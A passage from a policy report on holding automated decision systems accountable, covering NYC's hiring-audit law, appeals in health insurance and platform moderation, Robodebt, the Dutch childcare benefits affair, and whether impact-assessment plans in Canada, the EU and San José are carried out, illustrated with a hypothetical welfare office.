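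This lets outsiders examine the system, but the department chooses the reviewer, and the official who considers the report also runs the programme. The guide doesn't give reviewers the power to stop a launch. Their main leverage is publication, since a department that ignored a major issue would have to defend itself in public, although a summary could make the issue sound milder. A reviewer could also notice that a department had rated its system too low, but a department that wrongly rates its system at Level I never has to find a reviewer.

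### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page.

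The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. Regulators in the United States often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with this law, though it might face a lawsuit under another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

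#### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. Eleven employers had published both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers read it.

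The students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. Most employers in the sample were ones that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only months old.

The researchers found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the audit where nobody can find it or may have paid for an audit and chosen not to publish the result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

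Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. The rules cover a score if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the score half the weight and splits the rest equally between the interview and references therefore needs an audit. Another company using the same tool needs none if it gives the score and the interview 40% each and never lets the score overrule other conclusions. Job applicants can't see the weights, and a company can change them.

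Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned that the draft rules defined the tools too narrowly. The law firm Proskauer read the draft similarly, advising that a tool was probably outside the law if its output was not the only or most significant factor in a decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to inquiries for *Null Compliance*, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls employers' discretion over coverage "unfettered".

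The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it. Employers have a motive to do so because a bad ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the penalty under Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Researchers therefore cannot use the published ratios to judge whether hiring tools in the city have become fairer.

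#### Enforcement since 2023

The city department responsible for enforcing the law had little capacity to do so. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law and that it had received few complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible for enforcing the law. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises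 Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Because all 32 had published audits, the state's more careful review couldn't show how many employers had failed to publish a required audit. *Null Compliance* had said the department couldn't investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

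The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, search for violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found.

Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, has since become commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes could lead to better investigations under Local Law 144, though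 the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. More staff won't change the law's definition, so an employer could still avoid an audit by giving its tool slightly less weight.

### Newer duties for large AI developers

Several US states now place duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

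Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The delay gives auditors time to develop methods and hire people who understand the models, whereas New York City's employers had to find auditors when the industry barely existed.

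The value of the Illinois audits will depend partly on the standard auditors use. If they checked only whether a company had followed its own framework, a company with weak promises could pass every year. These laws will also do little for the welfare applicant, because most companies that sell scoring tools to city offices are much too small to be covered and don't develop frontier models.

### Can audits be more than a formality?

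Organisations can learn to pass audits without changing anything else. New York City's Local Law 144 makes this easy, because employers choose and pay their auditors, decide whether the law covers them and cannot fail, whatever the audit finds. One public commenter on the city's rules argued that auditors should themselves be regulated.

*Null Compliance* cites research on pollution control that found false data from both companies and the auditors they had hired. In one of the studies it cites, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The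 auditors' reports became more accurate and the plants polluted less. Bias in a hiring tool is harder to measure than emissions, but AI auditors who depend on their clients have the same conflict of interest.

Someone also has to check organisations that report nothing. New York could require every large employer to declare that it uses a covered tool or explain why it thinks it does not, and then inspect a random sample. Suppose inspectors visited a random 50 of the 253 employers in the study that had jobs in the city but no visible audit. If 10 were using a covered tool, the city could estimate that about 50 of the 253 should have published an audit. A false declaration would be easier to punish than silence, though employers would object to the paperwork.

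Outside reviewers should also return to check whether their recommendations have been carried out. In 2023 the State Comptroller made three recommendations about how New York City agencies use AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that when the auditors followed up in August 2026, the city had only partly carried out each one and had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. The city still relied on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). City officials pointed out that their latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. The auditors could not force the city to finish the work, but their follow-up showed councillors and voters what was still missing.

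For the welfare office, the city's auditor could choose the reviewer and pay from the auditor's own budget. The reviewer would draw 200 closed cases at random, including some that the tool had not flagged, and compare the logs with what happened to the applicants. The auditor would publish all the findings except personal data. If wrongful delay exceeded 75 weeks a month, the council would have to decide at its next meeting whether to suspend the tool. At two hours a case, the review would take 400 hours, or about 11 weeks of one person's work. That is a lot of work for a small city every year, but the city could alternate full reviews with smaller samples, as long as the office did not know in advance which cases the reviewer would pick.

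## Complaint, appeal and repair

An outside review of 200 closed cases may find that the welfare office has been stopping payments on poor evidence, but a family that can't pay this month's rent needs an answer sooner. In the office's hypothetical trial, caseworkers cleared 450 of the 1,500 wrong flags, but the other 1,050 applicants waited six weeks for money they were owed. Better software and more careful reviews could reduce that number but probably not to zero, so the plan also needs a way to help people when these safeguards fail.

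A complaint is about how a system or an organisation works, for example that the tool flags everyone who does shift work. It may lead the office to change the tool without restarting anyone's payment. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to the market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but that authority does not decide whether an applicant gets her May payment. An appeal asks someone to change a particular decision. The last two steps of the mitigation hierarchy deal with harm already done. Restoration undoes it, and compensation makes up for what nobody can undo.

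### What makes an appeal work

People need to know that a decision has been made and that they can challenge it. In a 2023 survey of insured Americans, only 40% believed they had a legal right to take an insurer's refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

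People also need to be able to afford an appeal. In January 2026 the US government started WISeR, a programme in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance for older people, will cover certain treatments. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor or hospital can appeal against a refusal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim. If they won't risk working unpaid, the patient gets neither the treatment nor a formal appeal.

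The reviewer needs material beyond the disputed output, such as an applicant's payslip. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews social media platforms' decisions at users' request, often lacked such material. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the platform had not supplied the disputed content in 72% of the centre's decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, so the centre found for the user by default. These decisions don't bind the platforms, and many users were left frustrated.

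An answer also has to come in time. The centre took 65 days on average, longer than the welfare office's whole six-week delay. In WISeR, companies are supposed to answer requests for treatment within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days, according to government records obtained by EFF, a digital rights group. The *WISeR snapshot report* from Senator Cantwell's office describes a hospital system in Washington State where urgent approvals went from taking one day to taking 15 to 20 days.

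People can suffer while they wait for even a fairly quick appeal. Doctors told the government that WISeR patients had cried in pain during the delays. The welfare office could avoid most of the harm from waiting by continuing to pay applicants until it decides their appeals.

### Which conditions the law requires

For fully automated decisions with significant effects, EU data protection law covers some of these conditions:

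| Condition | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the decision | Information about automated decision-making, and an explanation on request | Whether people understand that they can challenge the result |
| Affording the appeal | Free handling of requests | The cost of advice, evidence and time off work |
| A reviewer who looks again | Human intervention, and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | How independent the reviewer must be |
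| A timely answer | A response within one month, or three in complex cases | Faster answers when someone may miss the rent |
| No harm while waiting | No general duty to suspend the decision | Whether payments continue |

The rights in the third row apply when an organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent. If it relies on a law that authorises automated decisions, as a welfare office probably would, that law only has to contain "suitable" safeguards. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) calls this requirement vague and the whole article an unenforceable, second-class right. There has been some enforcement, though, as in 2021, when the Italian regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it lacked these safeguards for its riders.

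UK law requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. In its draft guidance, the ICO says that frequent reversals of these decisions may point to a fault in the system.

Some laws already require ways to complain or appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to handle complaints free of charge and forbids them from deciding them by automation alone. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that welfare authorities must offer a hearing before they end someone's benefits, so payments continue until the hearing.

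### How many people appeal, and how many win

The best figures on appeals come from US health insurance. They include all refusals, whether or not the insurer used AI. The programmes in the table include Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare cover, Medicaid managed care, in which they cover people on low incomes, and the marketplaces, which sell individual insurance under the Affordable Care Act.

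| Refusals | Year | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, largest insurers | 2025 | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, before treatment, largest insurers | 2025 | Not published | 47% |
| Federal marketplace, before treatment, largest insurers | 2025 | Not published | 43% |
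| Federal marketplace, claims after treatment | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |

The first row is from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and counts partial successes. The 2025 figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% isn't evidence of a trend. Insurers had to publish only percentages for 2025, which don't show how many patients appealed.

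When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, a step the other two programmes lack. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review makes insurers check their refusals more carefully, which could explain part of the higher success rate.

Platform moderation is more clearly automated. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from the platforms' own reports that the largest platforms in the EU reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million user complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok but 9.6% at YouTube. The overall rate was 30% over the first two years of the Digital Services Act, according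 to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Users took only 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints. Maynard reports that 85.5% of the decided disputes went against the platform, but this figure probably includes default decisions. At Appeals Centre Europe, counting default decisions as wins for users would raise their success rate from 59% to 88%.

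People who complain too often can also lose access to the complaint process. Platforms imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same half-year, nearly all of them on YouTube. Some limit is reasonable when a few users send thousands of complaints, but a platform that rejects most complaints also decides which were unfounded.

### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

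Someone with a strong case, good records and free time is more likely to appeal than someone who is ill or has lost the paperwork, so the people who appeal are not a random sample.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram worldwide was wrong. The large social platforms that Maynard groups together reversed their decisions in between 30% and 46% of complaints. Both figures can be right, because the first covers all removals and the second covers only decisions that users complained about. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 10 of the 100 users with a wrongly removed post appeal, along with 18 of the other 900, and the reviewers make no mistakes, then 10 of the 28 appeals (36%) succeed, although only 10% of removals were wrong.

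The error rate can also be higher than the share of decisions reversed on appeal. In Medicare Advantage, appeals overturned about 9% of all refusals in 2024, but about 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unappealed ones were correct, to about 98%, if none were. Even the 9% is uncertain, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor sends in a missing document. Finding the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of the unchallenged decisions.

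When doctors appeal few refusals, companies also have less incentive to avoid wrong ones. WISeR companies earn money from refusals unless an appeal reverses them. If doctors appealed as rarely and as successfully as in Medicare Advantage, a company would lose its payment for only about one refusal in eleven.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an agency can lose appeals and continue the same practice. It used a fixed formula, not machine learning. When someone's tax records didn't match the earnings they had reported and they didn't provide better information, a program spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work.

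Automation did the matching, the averaging and much of the debt calculation, so the agency could pursue far more people than before. Ministers and officials decided to treat an average as proof. Staff had previously asked employers for records when figures didn't match, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would be unlawful without new legislation. From March 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government accepted these rulings for the people concerned, did not appeal them to a higher court, and kept using the method on everyone else. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid.

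Most of the A$1.8 billion in the first round of robodebt repair was restoration, in which the government refunded about A$750 million it had collected and cancelled debts that people had never owed. The compensation was much smaller, with about A$112 million distributed in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. News reports often describe the full A$1.8 billion as a payout, as does InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

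A royal commission later uncovered more evidence of what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024. The court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, more than nine years after the first tribunal ruling. The judge, Beach (2026), called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

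The repair again depended on victims taking action. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who failed to register by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to compensation. About 125,000 people registered, according to the broadcaster SBS, which puts the average payment at A$3,800. The government had raised unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that in September 2026 the government announced a law to exempt the money from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, the compensation could have reduced a person's next benefit payment.

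### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, automation mainly affected whom officials investigated. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored highly. They also selected whole groups of parents, such as the customers of a childcare agency under suspicion, without using the model.

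Officials, not the model, set the debts, using an all-or-nothing rule that predated the model. The rule let them reclaim a full year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. A fairer model would have changed who was investigated, but the rule would still have ruined families who made small mistakes.

Officials often stopped payments before asking parents to prove they were entitled to them, sometimes without telling them which document was missing. In 2017 an internal legal adviser warned that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that year.

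Parents could appeal to independent judges, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. An independent reviewer is little help if the reviewer applies the same harsh rule as the agency.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and parents with larger losses could apply for more. Paying a flat sum is quicker than proving every loss, although it gives some people more than they lost. The individual assessments took much longer and were still unfinished in 2025. The government had set aside about €500 million in 2020, but within two years the expected cost had passed €5 billion.

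### From one appeal to every similar case

Suppose 5% of the welfare office's 1,050 wrongly flagged applicants appeal and 90% of them win. The office corrects about 47 decisions:

1,050 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 47

The other 1,003 applicants wait the full six weeks. If each successful appeal takes two weeks, it saves the applicant four. Together, the successful appeals save 188 of the 6,300 weeks that applicants would otherwise wait. Doubling the number of appeals would still leave more than nine in ten applicants without a correction.

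One of those appeals could help many more people if the office looked for its cause. Suppose an applicant wins at the end of February because a payslip shows that her earnings rose through overtime. The reviewer checks other files and finds that the tool treats any such rise as a sign of error. If people with irregular earnings still receive three-fifths of the 1,050 wrong flags a year, this problem affects 630 people. About 105 of them have already had their payments stopped by the end of February. If the office immediately stops suspending payments for this reason, the other 525 never face the delay. That helps 11 times as many people as individual appeals would and avoids 3,150 weeks of waiting.

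Platforms have similar faults. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a single bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025. Waiting for each user to appeal would make little sense when the company could fix the bug and restore the posts.

Correcting cases as a group also has risks. Some people whose earnings rose will have made real errors, so the office should restart payments to everyone in the group but finish checking their files. It also needs to log the reason for each flag so that it can find similar cases. The plan could require the head of payments to search all open and recent files whenever two appeals succeed for the same reason in one month. Such a rule would have required the Australian government to re-examine its averaged debts in 2017.

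The 105 applicants whom the correction reaches too late could receive €20 from the office for each week of wrongful delay, without having to file a claim. Paying all 1,050 wrongly flagged applicants this way would cost at most €126,000 a year and give the office a reason to shorten its investigations. The payment might cover a late fee on the rent, but an applicant who had lost a flat would still need an individual assessment and practical help to find another.

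## Whether written plans are carried out

A welfare office's rule that two successful appeals trigger a search of similar files helps applicants only if staff run the search. Many organisations have made written commitments of this kind for their AI systems, but much less is known about whether they carried them out. Researchers can usually read what an organisation publishes and interview the people involved. They can rarely compare a promised measure with what staff did, or with what happened to the people affected.

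### Canada's published assessments

Canada is a useful case because its federal departments must publish their impact assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board, which had issued the rules. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*.

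It is hard to tell whether 22 assessments are too few. The government's AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies, but not all of them need an assessment, since some are early projects or tools that play no part in decisions about people. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the systems are for internal use. Internal use doesn't necessarily exempt a system, because staff may use it to help sort visa applications, for example. Someone would have to check which systems in the register the directive covers.

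The register would be less useful for checking whether departments carry out their measures. Its entries describe what a system can do, what data it uses and who built it. According to Das and colleagues, the entries tend to omit staff training, the decisions left to staff and how staff deal with uncertain results. An outsider would need this information to find out whether the human oversight described in a plan exists.

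The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

### The visa triage system

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the published assessment of one system with visa applicants' accounts. The immigration department uses the system to sort overseas applications for temporary visas by complexity. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse one, and they make the final decision on every application. The department put the system at Level II, for moderate impact, and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because of these limits.

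The department also states that officers don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis. This could be a strong protection against automation bias, since officers can't defer to a score they never see. But they might still guess that the system had doubts about any file it didn't approve. Outsiders can check only part of what the department lists:

| Measure | What outsiders can see | What they would still need |
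|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A report by the National Research Council, a federal research body | A review of officers' decisions, because the Council mainly assessed the modelling |
| A model that people can interpret | The Council's description of it as a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests | The tests themselves and their effect on each application |
| Officers make all refusals | The department's statement | Refusal rates for each complexity level |
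| Bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides | The department's statement that it has documented processes | The test results and the logs |

The department may well do everything it lists, but it repeatedly notes that many of the supporting documents are not public. It has a reason to keep the exact sorting rules secret, because applicants could tailor their answers to them, but that reason is much weaker for bias test results.

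Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation, so the answers don't give much detail. Outsiders can learn more from a supporting document. For a different tool, which handles work permits for young people, the department also published its analysis of effects by gender, age and other characteristics. Kaye reports that immigration lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. One of them, William Tao, had previously asked for such analyses with little success.

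Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada to learn about applicants' experiences, and closely studied the roughly 5% that concerned temporary visas. Applicants compared waiting times and tried to work out what officers wanted from each other's refusals. One described a friend who was refused a visa for a four-hour stopover because of insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for the stay. Another wanted her parents to visit before she gave birth in November and didn't know whether to reapply.

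These people had trouble understanding the decisions and planning around them, which is hard to reconcile with "little to no impact". However, the posts cannot show that the system caused any particular refusal or delay. Reddit posters are also not typical of all applicants, and those approved quickly have less reason to write. The department would have to publish waiting times for each complexity level to show whether the system makes some people wait longer.

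### Interviews across five EU countries

FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, published the study *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* in December 2025. It covers AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and also held focus groups and interviews with people whose rights were at stake.

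Providers generally knew about the risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many had not considered other rights. For example, providers of tools that assess children's reading often did not consider how a wrong result might affect a child's right to education. In the welfare office, a provider could similarly secure applicants' data and make wrong flags equally common across groups without considering that a wrongly flagged applicant might be unable to pay rent. Its plan would then include no measure against that harm.

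Many providers said they used human oversight to reduce risk. FRA warns that overseers may rely too much on a system or miss its mistakes, and it describes the measures in use as fragmented and their effectiveness as unproven. Human oversight had also failed in many of the experiments with recruiters, doctors and programmers. Providers may have chosen it because they can add a reviewer without redesigning the product, and because the AI Act requires oversight anyway.

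Some systems may never get a plan, because the AI Act lets an organisation treat a system as outside the high-risk category if it performs only simple or preparatory tasks, such as file handling. FRA wants regulators to apply this exception narrowly, because an inaccurate result at the preparatory stage can still affect someone's rights.

### The Dutch pilots

The Dutch government tried out its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) with 15 organisations in 2023, including municipalities, provinces and the tax authority. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Utrecht University and a government technology unit guided the organisations through the assessment. The standard format was five hours of discussion among three to twenty people, usually spread over two or three days.

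Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or put into use, so they were checking afterwards whether they had covered the risks. Some had not thought beforehand about why they were doing the assessment. Straatman and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the assessment is for, who will receive the completed document, who owns it and whether anyone must keep it up to date. Several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question adequately. Participants also criticised the form for lacking an action list, so a team could finish it without writing down what anyone would do next.

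The participants still liked the FRAIA process. Those who had been sceptical were "always positively surprised", and one organisation said the process had revealed problems it needed to act on, including some outside the project. These reactions are encouraging, but Utrecht University had designed FRAIA and the organisations had all volunteered. The organisers had wanted only municipalities but widened the invitation because too few applied. Straatman and colleagues point out that an organisation with a very controversial algorithm was unlikely to come forward. The university also did not normally have access to the completed documents, and the evaluation took place right after the sessions, too early to show whether anyone had acted on those documents.

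### San José's cameras

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether AI could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove periodically through one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise objects including potholes, illegally dumped rubbish, and tents and vehicles in which people might be living.

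The city's digital privacy office was already working with the research institute Data & Society on an impact assessment that involved local community groups. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents feared the city would use the software to penalise people living in vehicles, who needed housing and support instead. Residents wanted to know what the software was for and questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which no change to the software could fix.

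While the assessment was under way, the *Guardian* ran a front-page story on the pilot that raised many of the same concerns. After a public outcry, the city dropped its plans to detect encampments and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese conclude that journalism was better at getting the city to act, and that organisations often respond more to political backlash and legal liability than to documented concerns. The sequence of events supports them, but we can't tell from it what the city would have done without the article. The assessment was supposed to inform the city's findings before any wider use, so the city might have dropped the same features later. The assessment also seems to have affected the outcome, because it gave the city an alternative that residents wanted. City staff thought that publishing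 the assessment earlier would have answered some of the concerns in the article.

Young and Kneese work for the institute that carried out the assessment, which makes their admission of the assessment's limits more credible. They recommend that future assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, publish early findings and consider working with journalists. However, a city may refuse to open its projects to assessors who might brief the press.

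### Why measures don't happen

Nobody has counted how often plans fail for each reason, but several problems recur in these cases.

#### The assessment comes too late

Once an organisation has bought a system, changing it costs more and dropping it means admitting a mistake. Most of the Dutch organisations were in this position, and San José's vehicle was already collecting images. But assessing a system before it exists is also difficult. One developer in the Dutch pilots warned of a catch-22, because many questions have no good answer at an early stage. The welfare office could avoid this by signing a three-month trial contract before a long one. After about 500 flags, it could estimate roughly how many were wrong and still leave cheaply.

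#### Nobody has paid for the measures

Suppose the welfare office's plan includes a 20-minute review of each flag (667 hours a year), a sample of 300 unflagged applications (100 hours) and the annual outside review (400 hours). Together these take about 32 weeks of one person's work every year. If the budget covers only the software licence, caseworkers will have to fit the reviews in between other tasks and will probably shorten them. The assessment itself can also add to the cost, since some outside developers in the Dutch pilots said they would have to charge their clients for the time it takes.

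#### The wording is too vague to fail

If an office writes, "We will monitor the tool regularly for unfair outcomes and take appropriate action," a manager could claim to have done this by glancing at a chart once a year, even if the tool still wrongly flagged people with irregular earnings far more often than others. Templates can encourage such vague entries. A student in a classroom study of three templates noticed that the Canadian questionnaire often asks whether a procedure exists, but lets the department write its own and does not specify what it should contain. The department then receives points for its answer under the Canadian scoring rule.

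#### The person who wrote the plan can't carry it out

The people who started the Dutch pilots included privacy advisers, data protection officers and an ethics consultant. People in these roles are often well placed to notice a risk, but they don't usually control payment rules or staffing. If the head of payments has never agreed to a measure, an adviser can do little more than send reminders.

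#### Nobody outside reads it

Some students in the classroom study complained that no one oversaw their answers or that they didn't know how anyone would review them. In real organisations, authors who expect no readers have little reason to replace vague sentences with numbers. Publishing the document helps only if outsiders can find it and tell what is missing, which was already difficult with New York City's hiring audits. FRA argues that self-assessment works only when independent, well-resourced bodies with expertise in fundamental rights back it up.

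### The case for the process

Someone who has run these assessments might object that this section puts too much weight on documents. Engineers and caseworkers who spend a day discussing a system may later design it differently for reasons that the plan doesn't record. If an organisation abandons a project because of the discussion, it may not publish an assessment, so a collection of published assessments will leave out some of the greatest successes.

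*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), a classroom study, offers the most direct evidence that an assessment changes how people think. In it, 38 students worked in teams, playing scientists, product managers and user representatives at a company with a realistic video chatbot. Half of the teams had a general-purpose chatbot, and the other half had one that interviewed job applicants. Each team had one 80-minute class to complete a template from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's council of chief information officers.

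Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Afterwards, more of them suggested specific actions, such as a way to check whether a recording is real.

These changes are small, and Johnson and Heidari did not test them for statistical significance. No group discussed the chatbot without a template, so an ordinary conversation might have worked as well. Students with an imaginary product also had no launch date or budget to defend.

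The templates seem to have influenced what the students noticed. Five students listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which includes a question about it. Several students who used the US template, the only one with a question about children, became concerned about children. This is good evidence that a question can lead people to notice a harm they had overlooked. It also suggests that a template with questions mainly about privacy and discrimination could leave people with the gaps that FRA found among providers.

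Evidence from real organisations is less systematic. In some Dutch pilots, discussion uncovered ethical problems so serious that the team had to take the case back to the people responsible, even though no fundamental right was affected. Young and Kneese observed that contact with residents made city workers more sensitive to public concerns. Young and Kneese also consider a slower timetable valuable in itself. Canadian officials told Kaye that assessments had improved over five years, particularly once departments involved lawyers and subject experts as well as IT staff. The officials are well informed but not neutral, because they run the programme.

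One of the few documented design choices concerns the visa system. The National Research Council recommended that the immigration department try more complex models, which might have predicted better, but the department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. The need to account for the system may have influenced that choice, though the department might have preferred decision trees anyway.

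This makes it plausible that assessments improve some systems, but it doesn't justify crediting an organisation with improvements it cannot describe. If a discussion led the welfare office to stop withholding payments, the office could easily record the old rule, the new one and the date of the change.

### How to find out

A published plan can show that an organisation has considered a harm and promised a measure, but not whether staff carried out the measure, whether the harm decreased or what would have happened without the plan. A missing document is also ambiguous, because an office may do careful work and publish none of it.

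Interviews can reveal why a measure stalled, which documents seldom do. But people forget, and they have reasons to present their work favourably. Even honest accounts can be wrong, as with the recruiters and bankers who misjudged how much they had relied on AI. Interviews with volunteers also can't show what share of all plans fail.

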